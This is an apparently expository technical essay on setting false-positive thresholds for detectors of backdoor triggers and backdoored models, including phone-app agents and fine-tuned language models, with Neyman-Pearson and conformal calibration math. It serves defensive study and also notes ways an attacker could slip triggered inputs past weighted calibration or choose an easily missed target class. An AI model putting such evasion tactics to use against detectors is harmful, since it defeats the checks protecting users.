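Tong, Feng and Li (2016) designed the rule for any classifier that produces a score, in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*. For n = 1,000 and α = 5%, the sum is 6.0% at the 961st score and 4.3% at the 962nd, so with δ = 5% the threshold is the 962nd score.

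Vovk had already stated the same condition for conformal predictors in 2012, tracing it to the classical theory of tolerance regions. He also shows that the condition is both necessary and sufficient for continuous scores, so no rank below the 962nd can give this guarantee, whatever the score or clean distribution.

Tong and colleagues used a simulation to show why the calculation matters. They generated 1,000 datasets of 1,000 points each, half from a normal distribution with mean 0, representing clean inputs, and half from one with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. For each dataset they chose the lowest threshold that flagged at most 5% of the clean points. Only about half of these thresholds had a true FPR of 5% or less. Five-fold cross-validation, a common way to estimate error rates, did no better. With the exact rule, at least 95% of the thresholds had a true FPR within the cap.

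Here are the three thresholds for n = 1,000 and α = δ = 5%. The range covers the middle 90% of calibration sets.

| Method | Rank | Calibration scores above | Average FPR | Range of FPR | Chance that FPR exceeds 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | 951st | 49 | 5.0% | 3.9–6.2% | 48% |
| Exact binomial | 962nd | 38 | 3.9% | 2.9–5.0% | 4.3% |
| CBD | 993rd | 7 | 0.8% | 0.4–1.3% | about 10⁻¹⁴ |

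An overcautious threshold catches fewer triggered inputs. Suppose clean and triggered scores follow the two normal distributions used by Tong and colleagues. The threshold with the average guarantee, which has an FPR of 5.0%, would catch 64% of the triggered inputs. The one with the exact guarantee, at 3.9%, would catch 59%, and CBD's, at 0.8%, would catch 34%. The size of the loss depends on the detector. If triggered inputs score far above all clean ones, even CBD's threshold catches nearly all the triggered inputs.

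More calibration data narrows the gap. With 10,000 clean inputs, the average FPR under a 5% cap is about 4.6% for the exact rule and 3.6% for CBD.

Xian and colleagues cite Tong and colleagues' paper in their appendix for the form of the optimal detector, but don't use the paper's threshold rule. Replacing CBD's threshold with the exact one would need no new data or change to the score.

### How many clean inputs a low cap needs

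A 5% cap is loose for a busy service, and the choice of method matters far more at lower caps. CBD's threshold equation, F̂(λ) = 1 − α + ε, has no solution when the cap α is smaller than ε, because the right side exceeds 1. With 1,000 calibration inputs and δ = 5%, Theorem 1 therefore provides no guarantee for caps below about 4.3%.

In that case, Xian and colleagues set the threshold at the highest calibration score. Their theorem doesn't cover this fallback, but the exact calculation does. The FPR at the highest score exceeds α only if all n calibration scores fall below q, which has probability (1 − α)ⁿ. Setting this equal to δ gives

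α = 1 − δ^(1/n),

which is 0.30% for n = 1,000 and δ = 5%. The fallback is therefore safe for every cap down to 0.3%, far below the point where the theorem gives out.

CBD's fallback is also much stricter than necessary for most of that range. For a cap of 4%, the exact rule uses the 971st score, with an average FPR of 3.0%, while the fallback uses the 1,000th, with an average of 0.1%. In the example with two normal distributions, thresholds with these FPRs would detect 55% and 14% of triggered inputs respectively. For a cap of 1%, the exact rule uses the 996th score, and it has too little calibration data only for caps below 0.3%.

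Solving the same equation for n gives the smallest calibration set that can support a given cap, n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α). CBD needs n > ln(2/δ)/(2α²). For δ = 5%, the minimum numbers of clean inputs are:

| Cap α | Split conformal (average only) | Exact binomial | CBD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 | 738 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 | 18,445 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 | 1,844,440 |

The exact requirement is roughly 3/α, so a cap ten times lower needs ten times as much data, whereas CBD would need a hundred times as much because its requirement grows with 1/α². For a 0.1% cap, CBD would need about 30 times as many images as CIFAR-10 contains. That number is so large because of the inequality used in the proof, and a defender with a few thousand clean inputs can still achieve low false-alarm rates. Vovk's bound for small error rates, which is simple enough to solve by hand, would need only about 9,400 inputs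 at 0.1%.

With the minimum number of calibration inputs, each method has to use the highest calibration score as its threshold. With 59 inputs, the exact rule meets its 5% cap, but the FPR averages only 1.7%. Defenders should collect more than the minimum if they can, because the extra data allows a lower threshold under the same cap.

Tong and colleagues also give the figure of 59. They list 45 inputs for α = 10% with δ = 5%, and 29 for α = 5% with δ = 10%, but their formula gives 29 for the first case and 45 for the second.

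### Any score will do, including a useless one

These guarantees hold even if the score cannot detect backdoored inputs. If a detector ignored the input and assigned it a random score, all three thresholds would still limit false positives as guaranteed, but the detector's power would equal its FPR. The cap would also hold for a score that an attacker has learned to evade completely.

*Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) points out that the amount of data used to build the score affects only power. The false-positive cap requires no minimum amount, but too little data produces a poor score and so more missed detections.

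The defender has to fix the score before looking at the calibration set. If they try 20 scores and keep the one with the most convenient calibration results, a new clean input is no longer equally likely to land in any gap between calibration scores. Tong and colleagues avoid this problem by splitting the clean data in half, fitting the score on one half and setting the threshold on the other. Xian and colleagues break the rule by computing the mean and covariance for their latent-distance score from the calibration set itself. The new clean inputs also have to come from the same distribution as the calibration set, which may stop being true once the detector is in use.

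Tied scores can also cause problems. Suppose the digit detector that uses only the predicted class scores 1 for a "7" and 0 for anything else. About 100 of 1,000 clean images would score 1, so the 962nd score, which sets the threshold, would be 1. Flagging scores at or above the threshold would flag every 7, giving an FPR of about 10% when the cap is 5%. Flagging only scores strictly above it would satisfy the cap, and Tong and colleagues' bound covers this rule, but the detector would have no power because it would flag nothing.

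Xian and colleagues define their detector with "at or above" the threshold but write their algorithm with "above". The two are equivalent for continuous scores, which Theorem 1 assumes. In practice, the defender can break ties by adding a tiny random number to every score.

### RPP, a conformal bound for filtering training data

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, use the conformal threshold for a different task: looking for poisoned samples in a training set before anyone trains the final model on it. They first train a preliminary model on the suspect data, so that it learns any backdoor the data contains. They then add random noise to each sample and measure how much the model's class probabilities change. Three noisy copies of each sample are enough. The score, called randomized probability perturbation (RPP), is the largest change in any class probability, averaged over the copies.

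As with STRIP's blends, a strong trigger should survive the noise, so poisoned samples should have low RPP. The detector needs only the model's output probabilities and scores each sample separately, so a defender could in principle also use it to screen incoming inputs. A false alarm does less harm in Lin and colleagues' setting, where it removes one clean sample from a training set instead of refusing a user's request.

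They are particularly concerned with imbalanced data, in which some classes are much larger than others. On CIFAR-10 with classes of equal size, RPP caught 98.5% of samples poisoned with a BadNets patch at an FPR of 5.9%. When the largest class had 200 times as many images as the smallest, it caught 83.3% at an FPR of 14.3%. Most of the 12 methods they compared it with did considerably worse in that setting.

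Lin and colleagues calibrate with n clean samples, 100 by default, and flag any input whose RPP is at or below the ⌈α(n + 1)⌉-th smallest clean RPP. For α = 5%, that is the sixth smallest. A new clean score is equally likely to fall in any of the 101 gaps around the 100 calibration scores, and the lowest six are flagged, so the average FPR is 6/101, or 5.9%. Rounding down, as the usual conformal rule does when applied to low scores, would set the threshold at the fifth smallest and keep the average FPR under 5%.

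Both of the paper's theorems about this threshold are incorrect as written. Theorem 5.3 gives min(1, 1 + 1/(n + 1) − α) as a lower bound on the probability that a clean sample scores at or above the threshold. For continuous scores, with n = 100 calibration samples and α = 5%, this implies an average false positive rate of at most 4.0%, but the true average is 5.9%. At α = 0.5%, it implies a rate of zero, but the true average is about 1%. The proof counts one gap too many and then reverses an inequality when it removes the rounding.

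Theorem 5.4 bounds the FPR by α + 1/(n + 1), which is 6.0% in this example. Lin and colleagues state the bound for a particular calibration set, but the gap argument in their proof only bounds the average FPR over calibration sets. In the next step of the proof, they state that the FPR follows a Beta distribution, here Beta(6, 95). Under that distribution, about 44% of calibration sets give an FPR above the stated bound, and one in 20 gives an FPR above 10.2%. The theorem's other claim, that the FPR is very unlikely to exceed α by any fixed amount once n is large enough, is correct.

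Lin and colleagues' numerical check can't confirm the theorem, although the results appear to satisfy the bound. They drew calibration sets from 1,000 clean CIFAR-10 images 300 times, measured the FPR on the remaining images each time, and reported what they describe as its 95th percentile. For n = 100 and α = 5%, the reported values lie between 4.0% and 5.5%. The 95th percentile should be slightly above 10% whatever the distribution of scores, and even the average should be 5.9%, so the reported values must come from a different summary statistic or a slightly different threshold.

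False-alarm rates were much higher in the main experiments, where the FPR against BadNets reached 29.6% on CIFAR-10 and 31.2% on TinyImageNet with α = 5%. Even an unlucky set of 100 calibration samples wouldn't explain rates this high, so the calibration samples and the clean samples under inspection probably had different score distributions. Lin and colleagues used a class-balanced calibration set, but the inspected data was imbalanced. The preliminary model had also trained on the inspected samples, which could make its predictions on them unusually stable and therefore suspicious. When the calibration set had the same imbalance as the training data, the FPR against BadNets ranged from 0.5% to 13.7%.

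A defender with 100 clean samples could get a valid guarantee from the exact rule. For α = δ = 5%, it sets the threshold at the second smallest RPP, which gives an average FPR of 2.0%. CBD can't certify anything below 13.6% with so few samples. (Lin and colleagues also discuss a method called CBD, but theirs is an unrelated detector for whole models.)

Lin and colleagues also claim a guarantee about power, which the threshold alone can't provide. According to their Theorem 5.1, RPP is certain to detect a poisoned sample if the trigger's size, the Euclidean length of the change it makes to the input, exceeds a certain value. Their proof derives a lower bound on the sample's RPP and shows that a low RPP implies a large trigger, but the theorem requires the converse.

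A counterexample is a large trigger that works only when every pixel is exactly right. Adding noise would switch the backdoor off and sharply change the class probabilities, so the sample would have a high RPP and the detector would pass it as clean. RPP catches most of the triggers that Lin and colleagues tried, but that experimental result covers only those triggers.

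## What the cap promises in use

The cap of Xian and colleagues requires calibration inputs and later clean inputs to be drawn independently from the same distribution. In practice, either the independence or the shared distribution can fail.

Independence can fail during data collection. Suppose the 1,000 calibration images show only 100 scenes, with ten almost identical images of each. The exact rule's threshold, the 962nd score, is then effectively the 97th of 100, and the chance that the FPR exceeds 5% is 26% instead of 4.3%. Keeping one image per scene restores the guarantee, but the exact rule then uses the 99th of 100 scores, which lowers the average FPR to 2.0% and reduces detection power.

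### When clean inputs change

After deployment, clean inputs can drift: a lens gets dirty, or snow covers the road signs. Let P be the distribution of clean inputs at calibration, P′ their distribution in use, and A the set of inputs the detector flags. If the original cap holds, the arithmetic behind the ceiling on power gives

FPR in use = P′(A) ≤ P(A) + TV(P, P′) ≤ α + TV(P, P′).

The FPR can come close to this limit. If the FPR was 5% and a tenth of the clean traffic now comes from a new camera whose images all score above the threshold, it rises to 14.5%, just under the limit of 15%. The limit rises proportionally more when the cap is low, because the same distance is added to any cap. If the original FPR was 0.1%, a new camera that supplies only 1% of the traffic could raise it to 1.1%.

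Many shifts raise the FPR by less than this. For example, if clean scores are normally distributed and their mean rises by half a standard deviation, an FPR of 3.9% becomes about 10%, whereas the first bound allows up to 24%.

Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *IDEA* for a detector that screens the individual steps of AI agents operating phone apps. With thresholds set for a 1% FPR, it flagged between 0.4% and 1.1% of clean steps in apps outside the calibration data. Six harmless changes to the inputs left the rate at 0.5–0.9%. But those changes were mild and didn't make the agent's internal state look more unusual. Kou and colleagues acknowledge that the detector will flag an input that moves that state the way a trigger does, whether or not there is a backdoor.

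In the worst random split of the data, the FPR reached 2.3%. This can occur without any distribution shift, because the split conformal calibration used only roughly 300 steps. About 6% of calibration sets of that size give a true FPR above 2%.

If the defender knows how the clean inputs have changed, weighted conformal p-values can correct for it. Each input x gets a weight w(x), the density of clean inputs in use divided by their density at calibration. The p-value of a new input x is

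p(x) = [w(x) + Σ w(xᵢ) over calibration inputs scoring at least as high as x] / [w(x) + Σ w(xᵢ) over all calibration inputs].

If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary conformal p-value. With correct weights, flagging inputs with p(x) ≤ α keeps the average FPR over calibration sets at or below α, though the FPR for a particular set can exceed α.

Weighting reduces the effective sample size. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 calibration images show daylight and 100 show night, but half of the images in use are night scenes. Each daylight image gets a weight of 0.56 and each night image a weight of 5, so the result depends heavily on the 100 night images. The effective sample size, by the common formula (Σw)²/Σw², is about 360.

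A worse problem is that the defender usually has to estimate the weights from live traffic, which may include triggered inputs. The calibration data contains no triggered inputs, so even a few in the traffic can produce enormous estimated weights. An input's own weight appears in the numerator of its p-value, so an input with a large weight can't have a low p-value, however suspicious its score. With 1,000 calibration inputs of average weight 1 and α = 1%, the detector can never flag an input whose weight is above about 10. An attacker who sends enough triggered inputs could therefore get them treated as an ordinary shift in the data, such as a change in the weather. Basing the weights only on something a trigger is unlikely to affect, such as the time of day, avoids most of this risk, but the weights then correct only for shifts in that variable.

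Recalibration is simpler. The defender collects fresh clean inputs under current conditions and uses them to set a new threshold. The exact rule requires only a small number of inputs, but someone has to confirm that they are clean.

Each new threshold is also another chance to exceed the cap. Over twelve monthly recalibrations with δ = 5%, the chance that at least one threshold exceeds it can be as high as 46%. Setting δ to 0.42% each month keeps the risk for the whole year within 5%. With 1,000 inputs a month, the smaller δ moves the threshold only from the 962nd score to the 968th and lowers the average FPR from 3.9% to 3.3%.

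### Triggered inputs in the calibration set

A defender who recalibrates on live traffic may collect triggered inputs by mistake. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 calibration inputs are triggered and score higher than all 800 clean ones. The split conformal threshold for a 5% cap, the 951st score, then lies among the triggered scores, with only 49 of the 200 above it. The FPR is close to zero, well under the cap, but the detector catches only about 25% of triggered inputs. The stricter thresholds catch even fewer, 19% for the exact rule and 4% for CBD.

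Xian and colleagues' own detector might suffer further, because it computes the clean mean and covariance from the same calibration set. Triggered inputs in that set would pull the mean towards themselves and so look less unusual.

A little contamination does much less harm. If only ten of the 1,000 inputs are triggered, the 951st score still belongs to a clean input, and the average FPR falls from 5.0% to 4.0%. The cap is at risk only if the unwanted inputs score low. If an attacker added 200 inputs that scored below every clean one, the 951st score would be the 751st of the 800 clean scores, and the average FPR would rise to 6.2%.

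Discarding the most suspicious calibration inputs raises the FPR if the set was already clean. A defender who drops the top 200 scores from a clean set and applies the split conformal rule to the other 800 ends up with an FPR of about 24%. It is safer to control where the inputs come from, for example by photographing the road signs oneself. Inspecting live inputs by hand also helps, but it will miss triggers that people can't see.

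Selecting a reference set by score causes a similar problem. *CASCADE*, the image-text filter in *When Modalities Fail to Tango* (2026), first sorts pairs into clearly poisoned, clearly benign and undecided groups. It then uses conformal prediction to test the undecided pairs, with the clearly poisoned ones as the reference. Conformal guarantees require exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the reference and test scores is equally likely. Exchangeability is doubtful here because poisoned pairs that were easy to identify probably score differently from those that were not.

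### Rare classes

The cap limits the FPR averaged over all clean inputs, so some kinds of input can have far more false alarms than others. GTSRB has 43 classes of traffic sign. If they were equally common, a detector could flag every clean image from two classes and none from the rest, and its FPR would be only 4.7%. In general, a cap of α limits the FPR within a class only to α/p, where p is the class's share of clean inputs, so it sets no limit for a class whose share is below α.

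Kou and colleagues' detector spreads its false alarms very unevenly across clean steps. It first picks out the roughly 5% of clean steps where the agent's internal state is most unusual and examines only those more closely. It flags about one in seven of them, although its overall false positive rate is below 1%. Steps from apps absent from the agent's training were no more likely to be picked out, so the false alarms didn't fall mainly on unfamiliar apps.

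A separate threshold for each class would cap the FPR within each class. The defender doesn't know the true class of an incoming image, so both calibration images and new ones have to be grouped by predicted class. With 1,000 calibration images and 43 classes, each class gets about 23. That is enough for split conformal calibration at a 5% cap, but each class would still have a 31% chance of an FPR above 5%, so about 13 of the 43 classes would exceed the cap.

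The exact rule can't certify a cap below 12.2% with 23 images. For a 5% cap, it needs 59 images per class, or 2,537 in total. To be 95% sure that all 43 classes meet the cap at once, the defender needs 132 per class, or 5,676 in total. CBD would need 31,734 images even for a separate guarantee for each class, most of the 39,209 in GTSRB's training set.

Broader groups are a reasonable compromise. A thousand images could support 16 groups of at least 59, perhaps based on the shape and colour of the sign. The grouping also affects detection power, because a successful trigger sends its input to the attacker's target class, and that class's threshold determines whether the detector catches it. An attacker who knew this would choose a target class whose clean images already have high scores.

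### Models without a backdoor

A defender who screens every downloaded model will often be protecting a clean one, where every alarm on ordinary traffic is false. Pichler and colleagues complain about missing tests on clean models, and their complaint applies to Xian and colleagues, who plot the FPR only for backdoored models.

The paper's Theorem 1 refers to a "backdoored classifier", but its proof doesn't rely on the backdoor. The cap on false positives therefore also holds for a clean model, provided that the defender calibrates the threshold on that model instead of reusing one from another model.

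Kou and colleagues showed triggers to a clean agent, and showed backdoored agents the triggers for other backdoors. When an agent didn't follow the trigger, their detector usually flagged 0.8–1.2% of steps, about as many as without a trigger, although it flagged 3.7% for one combination of agent and trigger. The cap doesn't cover these inputs, because they contain triggers. The low rates show that the score responds mainly to a backdoor being activated, and much less to an odd picture on the screen.

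False alarms are a harder problem for scanners, which classify whole models, because scanners must be calibrated on clean models and few defenders have many. In *UMD* (2023), a baseline version of a scanner for image classifiers flagged every clean model, although its threshold was meant to give a 5% FPR.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) provides a more recent case. Its scanner scores a language model by comparing how fine-tuning changed its weights with the changes in clean fine-tuned models. It reports a backdoor if the score exceeds the highest score from a few clean models held back for calibration. Two other clean models exceeded that threshold by 5% and 6%, apparently because they were trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Khilar had measured the original FPR only on models trained with one recipe.

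Rescaling the weight changes to a typical size reduced the false alarms from two of six clean models to none, and the scanner still caught every backdoored model in that test. But six models are too few to establish a low FPR. Even with a true FPR of 39%, six clean models would all pass about one time in 20. The threshold for Qwen, one of the model families, is based on a single clean model, so by the rank argument, another clean model from the same recipe would have an even chance of exceeding it.

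### How many alarms are real

Even when the cap holds, nearly all alarms may be false. Suppose that ten inputs in a million are triggered and the detector has an FPR of 1% and a power of 95%. On average it catches 9.5 triggered inputs and flags about 10,000 clean ones, so only about one alarm in 1,050 is real. For half the alarms to be real, the FPR would have to fall to about 0.00095% with no loss of power. The exact rule would need about 315,000 clean inputs to certify that cap with δ = 5%.

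Whether 10,000 false alarms are acceptable depends on what happens to a flagged input. It might be practical for a service to run a slower check on 1% of its traffic, but not to refuse that many requests. If a second detector had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, counting only the inputs that both detectors flag would leave about 100 false alarms and nine correct detections. Two detectors that both react to unusual inputs would tend to flag the same clean ones, so the improvement would probably be smaller.

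The defender can instead limit the false discovery rate (FDR), which is the expected share of clean inputs among those flagged, counted as zero when none are flagged. The standard method, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, sorts the p-values of a batch of m inputs from lowest to highest. It finds the largest j for which the j-th p-value is at most jq/m, where q is the permitted FDR, and flags the inputs with the j lowest p-values.

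Conformal p-values complicate the proof because every input in the batch is compared with the same calibration set. If the calibration scores are low, all the p-values tend to be low. Bates and colleagues, in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2023), proved that despite this dependence, the FDR stays within q on average over calibration sets and batches.

If a batch of 1,000 contains 20 triggered inputs that all score above the 1,000 calibration inputs, the procedure at q = 10% flags all 20, along with about two clean inputs. But if only one input is triggered, the procedure will probably miss it, however high its score. Because the lowest possible p-value is 1/1,001, the procedure flags either at least ten inputs or none. Catching a lone triggered input in this batch would require 9,999 calibration inputs. Catching ten in a batch of a million would require about a million, so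 rare triggers remain hard to find even when the FDR is controlled.

The procedure also has to wait for a batch, so it doesn't suit a service that must answer each request immediately. It allows more false alarms as the number of correct detections grows, which an attacker could exploit. If 500 of the 1,000 inputs were triggered and scored above the whole calibration set, the procedure would flag about 26 of the 500 clean ones, an FPR of about 5%, compared with 0.2% when only 20 inputs were triggered.

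## Why the likelihood ratio catches the most triggered inputs

The cap on false positives holds for any score, so the defender can choose the one that catches the most triggered inputs. If the defender knew both the clean and triggered distributions, the best score would be the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation under the triggered distribution divided by its probability under the clean one.

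### A budget of false alarms

Take a detector that can only sort inputs into four kinds:

| Kind of input | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of clean inputs | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Share of triggered inputs | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.11 | 3.3 | 10 | 40 |

Flagging a kind of input adds its clean share to the FPR and its triggered share to the power, so the clean shares of the flagged kinds can total at most α. With α = 4%, flagging C and D brings the FPR to exactly 4% and the power to 70%. Flagging B alone would give an FPR of 6%, which is over the cap.

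The ratio is the power gained per unit of FPR when the defender flags a kind of input, so the defender starts with the highest ratio and works down. *The Shadow Price of Power* (2009), a teaching note, uses this reasoning to explain why the score is a ratio rather than, for example, the difference between the two probabilities. Both scores give the same order in the table, but they can disagree. Suppose one kind makes up 4% of clean inputs and 40% of triggered ones, while four other kinds each make up 1% of clean inputs and 15% of triggered ones. The first kind has the largest difference, and flagging it gives a power of 40% at an FPR of 4%. The other four have a higher ratio, 15 against 10, and flagging them all gives a power of 60% at the same FPR.

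The note's title refers to the threshold on the likelihood ratio, which is the marginal trade-off between power and false positives. In the table, raising the false positive cap from 4% to 5% would let the defender flag a sixth of B and gain 3.3 percentage points of power. Lowering it to 3% would force the defender to stop flagging a third of C and lose 10 points.

### The lemma and its proof

Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, proved that this works in general. Among all regions with the same probability under the default hypothesis, they looked for the one with the highest probability under the alternative, which they called the best critical region. It consists of the points where the likelihood ratio is above some constant. (They wrote the ratio the other way up, so their region has low values.)

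The Neyman-Pearson argument compares the region flagged by the likelihood ratio test with any other region that has the same false positive rate (FPR). Removing the overlap leaves two pieces with equal probability under the clean distribution. The ratio is above the threshold throughout the piece that only the ratio test flags, and below it throughout the other. The first piece must therefore have at least as much probability under the triggered distribution as the second.

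A version in algebra also covers detectors that flag some inputs at random. Let p(z) and q(z) be the clean and triggered densities of an observation z. Let f(z) be the probability that the ratio rule flags z, which is 1 when q(z) > t·p(z) and 0 when q(z) < t·p(z), with the threshold t chosen to make the FPR exactly α. Let g(z) be the same probability for any other detector whose FPR is at most α. Then at every z,

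[f(z) − g(z)] × [q(z) − t·p(z)] ≥ 0.

Where the second bracket is positive, f is 1 and g cannot exceed it. Where the second bracket is negative, f is 0 and g cannot be lower. Adding up over all z gives

power(f) − power(g) ≥ t × [FPR(f) − FPR(g)] ≥ 0,

because f spends the whole budget and g spends no more than that.

If another detector matches the ratio rule, both inequalities in the proof must be equalities. The two detectors can then disagree only where the ratio equals t, apart from sets of probability zero. TU Berlin's course text *Neyman-Pearson and the ROC* therefore describes the rule as "essentially unique".

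The lemma gives a tighter limit on power than the earlier bound, α + TV(P, Q). In the table, the total variation distance is 0.80, so the bound at α = 4% is 84%, but no detector can have a power above 70% at that α. A detector reaches the bound only when its threshold on the ratio is 1, which here means flagging B, C and D, for an FPR of 10% and a power of 90%.

### Ties

At α = 6%, flagging C and D gives a false positive rate of 4%, and flagging all of B would add another 6%. The optimal rule under the lemma therefore also flags a random third of B, which brings the false positive rate to 6% and raises the power from 70% to 76.7%.

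If a defender must flag either all or none of each kind of input, starting with the highest ratio doesn't always catch the most triggered inputs. Suppose one kind contains 1% of clean inputs and 20% of triggered ones, another contains 5% and 60%, and the false positive rate can't exceed 5%. Flagging the first kind, which has the higher ratio, gives a power of 20%, and adding the second would push the false positive rate to 6%. Flagging only the second gives a power of 60%. If the defender can flag a random fraction of a kind, flagging all of the first and four-fifths of the second gives 68%, the maximum.

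The complete rule therefore has two settings, a threshold t and a probability r of flagging an input whose ratio equals t. *Attack-Aware Noise Calibration for Differential Privacy* (2024) gives its false-positive rate, which in this notation is

FPR = P(ratio > t | clean) + r × P(ratio = t | clean).

The digit detector that flagged a random tenth of the 7s was a case of this.

If the ratio varies continuously, ties have probability zero and the defender doesn't need r. *Decision Making with Machine Learning and ROC Curves* (Feng, Hong and colleagues, 2019) points out that when a fixed rule can already reach the desired FPR, random flagging only reduces power. Random flagging also helps an attacker who can try again. If each submission of a triggered input of kind B has a one-in-three chance of being flagged, at least one of three submissions will get through 96% of the time. The defender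 could derive the random choice from a secret code applied to the input, so that identical inputs always get the same answer, but a tiny change to the input would still produce a new random choice.

### Only the ranking matters

Calibration sets the threshold at a rank among clean scores, so replacing the ratio with any increasing function of it changes the threshold but not which inputs the detector flags. The logarithm is the usual choice because it turns products into sums. The probability that an input is triggered, given what the detector observes, is another such function:

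P(triggered | z) = π₁q(z) / [π₁q(z) + π₀p(z)],

where π₁ and π₀ are the shares of triggered and clean inputs. If one input in 10,000 is triggered, this probability is only 0.4% for an input of kind D. If one in ten is triggered, it is 82%. The order D, C, B, A is the same in both cases, so the attacker can't make the rule suboptimal by sending more or fewer triggered inputs. A rule that minimised total errors would flag only D and C in the second case and nothing at all in the first.

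Neyman and Pearson wrote that such a rule governs behaviour over many cases but "tells us nothing" about whether the hypothesis is true in a particular case. At α = 4%, for example, the rule flags an input of kind D even when it is 99.6% likely to be clean.

According to *Optimal Symmetries in Binary Classification* (2024), a score that is optimal at every α must give two inputs equal values exactly when their likelihood ratios are equal. For a single α, it matters only which inputs the score flags. At 4%, for example, a score that ranked C above D would still flag both.

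The same paper notes that a classifier trained on clean and triggered inputs with a suitable loss function learns an increasing function of the likelihood ratio. A defender with enough triggered samples could therefore train such a classifier instead of estimating the densities, but the defender considered here has no triggered samples.

### The best ROC curve

The lemma holds at every α, so the ratio's ROC curve is at least as high as any other detector's at every FPR, whereas the curves of two imperfect scores can cross. For the inputs in the table, the ratio's curve passes through (1%, 40%), (4%, 70%) and (10%, 90%) before reaching the top right corner. Each kind of input contributes a straight segment whose slope is that input's likelihood ratio. *Identifying Phase Space Boundaries with Voronoi Tessellations* (2016), a physics paper, gives a geometric version of the lemma in which the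 best curve puts the steepest segments first.

Putting the steepest segments first also makes the best curve concave, so mixing thresholds loses power. A service that ran half its traffic at a 1% FPR and half at 10% would have an average FPR of 5.5% and a power of 65%. A single threshold with a 5.5% FPR would give a power of 75%. Feng and colleagues point out that if doctors judge as well as an algorithm but use different thresholds, their average result falls below the algorithm's curve.

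They also prove that a threshold that varies with the input's features can't beat a constant one. This result applies to setting a separate threshold for each predicted class, which would protect rare classes from false alarms. If the score is the true likelihood ratio, separate thresholds can't increase total power at the same overall FPR, and may reduce it. If the score is imperfect, they might increase power by correcting errors in how the score compares one class with another.

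A service could also send doubtful inputs to a slower check instead of deciding at once. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) studies rules that control both kinds of error by leaving some cases undecided. The optimal rule again uses the likelihood ratio, but with two thresholds, and leaves cases between them undecided. The thresholds coincide if some rule can meet both error limits while deciding every case.

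### A trigger that shifts a normal distribution

The likelihood ratio has a simple formula under two of Xian and colleagues' assumptions. The first is that clean observations follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. The second is that the trigger adds the same vector γ to every observation, so triggered observations have mean γ and the same covariance matrix.

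The clean density is proportional to exp(−½ zᵀΣ⁻¹z), and the triggered density is the same function of z − γ. The log of their ratio is

−½(z − γ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(z − γ) + ½ zᵀΣ⁻¹z = γᵀΣ⁻¹z − ½ γᵀΣ⁻¹γ.

The terms quadratic in z cancel because both distributions have the same Σ. This leaves a weighted sum of the features minus a constant. The constant doesn't affect the ranking, so the defender can use γᵀΣ⁻¹z as the score.

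On clean inputs this score has mean 0 and variance γᵀΣ⁻¹γ, which is the square of the separation Δ. On triggered inputs its variance is the same and its mean is Δ². After division by Δ, clean scores have a standard normal distribution and triggered scores have the same distribution shifted up by Δ. The defender sets the threshold at z₁₋α, the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α. If Φ(x) is the probability that such a variable is at most x, then

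power = Φ(Δ − z₁₋α).

For Δ = 3, the likelihood ratio test catches Φ(3 − 1.645), or about 91%, of triggered inputs at α = 5%, and Φ(3 − 2.326), or 75%, at α = 1%. The AUROC is Φ(Δ/√2), because the difference between a random triggered score and a random clean one has mean Δ and variance 2.

| Separation Δ | AUROC | Power at α = 5% | Power at α = 1% | Power at α = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 26% | 9% | 2% |
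| 2 | 0.92 | 64% | 37% | 14% |
| 3 | 0.98 | 91% | 75% | 46% |
| 4 | 0.998 | 99% | 95% | 82% |

No detector can beat these figures under the two assumptions. At a 0.1% FPR, the best possible detector would miss more than half of the triggered inputs, even though its AUROC is 0.98.

The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) works through the case of a single feature, where Δ is the signal-to-noise ratio, the size of the shift divided by the standard deviation. With more features, the direction of the shift also matters. If clean inputs have a standard deviation of 10 along one axis and 1 along another, a trigger that shifts inputs by 3 has Δ = 0.3 if the shift is along the first axis, or Δ = 3 if it is along the second. At α = 5%, the best possible power is 9% in the first case and 91% in the second.

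Features that the trigger does not change can still help detect it. Suppose two features each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9, and the trigger adds 1 to the first and nothing to the second. A detector that uses only the first feature has Δ = 1 and catches 26% of triggered inputs at α = 5%. The likelihood ratio's score is proportional to z₁ − 0.9z₂, which compares the first feature with the value predicted from the second. This raises Δ to 2.29 and the share of triggered inputs caught to 74%.

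Xian and colleagues' formula for the optimal score omits the factor ½ in the normal density. Their score is therefore the square of the likelihood ratio, which ranks inputs in the same order, so the omission is harmless. A misprint in their appendix matters more, because it makes the general statement of the optimal rule require only an FPR of at most α and a power of at least α. For Δ = 3 and α = 5%, a threshold with an FPR of 0.01% and a power of 24% meets both conditions but is far from optimal. For a continuous ratio, the correct condition is that the FPR equals α.

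The score is linear only if the trigger leaves the covariance unchanged. Neyman and Pearson found that when both the mean and the spread of a normal distribution differ between the hypotheses, the best rejection regions have spherical boundaries. If the alternative has the smaller spread, the best region is the inside of a sphere. A trigger that made the network represent all triggered inputs similarly would produce this smaller spread, and an input far beyond the triggered cluster could then be less suspicious than one inside it.

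### The ratio supplies the score, the calibration set the threshold

In practice the defender has to estimate the likelihood ratio, and the estimate may be poor. With a poor estimate, the detector catches fewer triggered inputs, but the false-positive cap still holds, as it does for any score fixed before calibration.

In the normal model, the loss of power has an exact formula. Let the defender use some other weighted sum of the features as the score, and let ρ be its correlation, over clean inputs, with the correct one. The trigger then shifts the defender's score by ρΔ standard deviations instead of Δ, so

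power = Φ(ρΔ − z₁₋α).

With Δ = 3 and the FPR fixed at α = 5%, the power is 91% for ρ = 1, 77% for ρ = 0.8 and 44% for ρ = 0.5. At ρ = 0 it is 5%, no better than random flagging, and a score with the wrong sign catches almost nothing.

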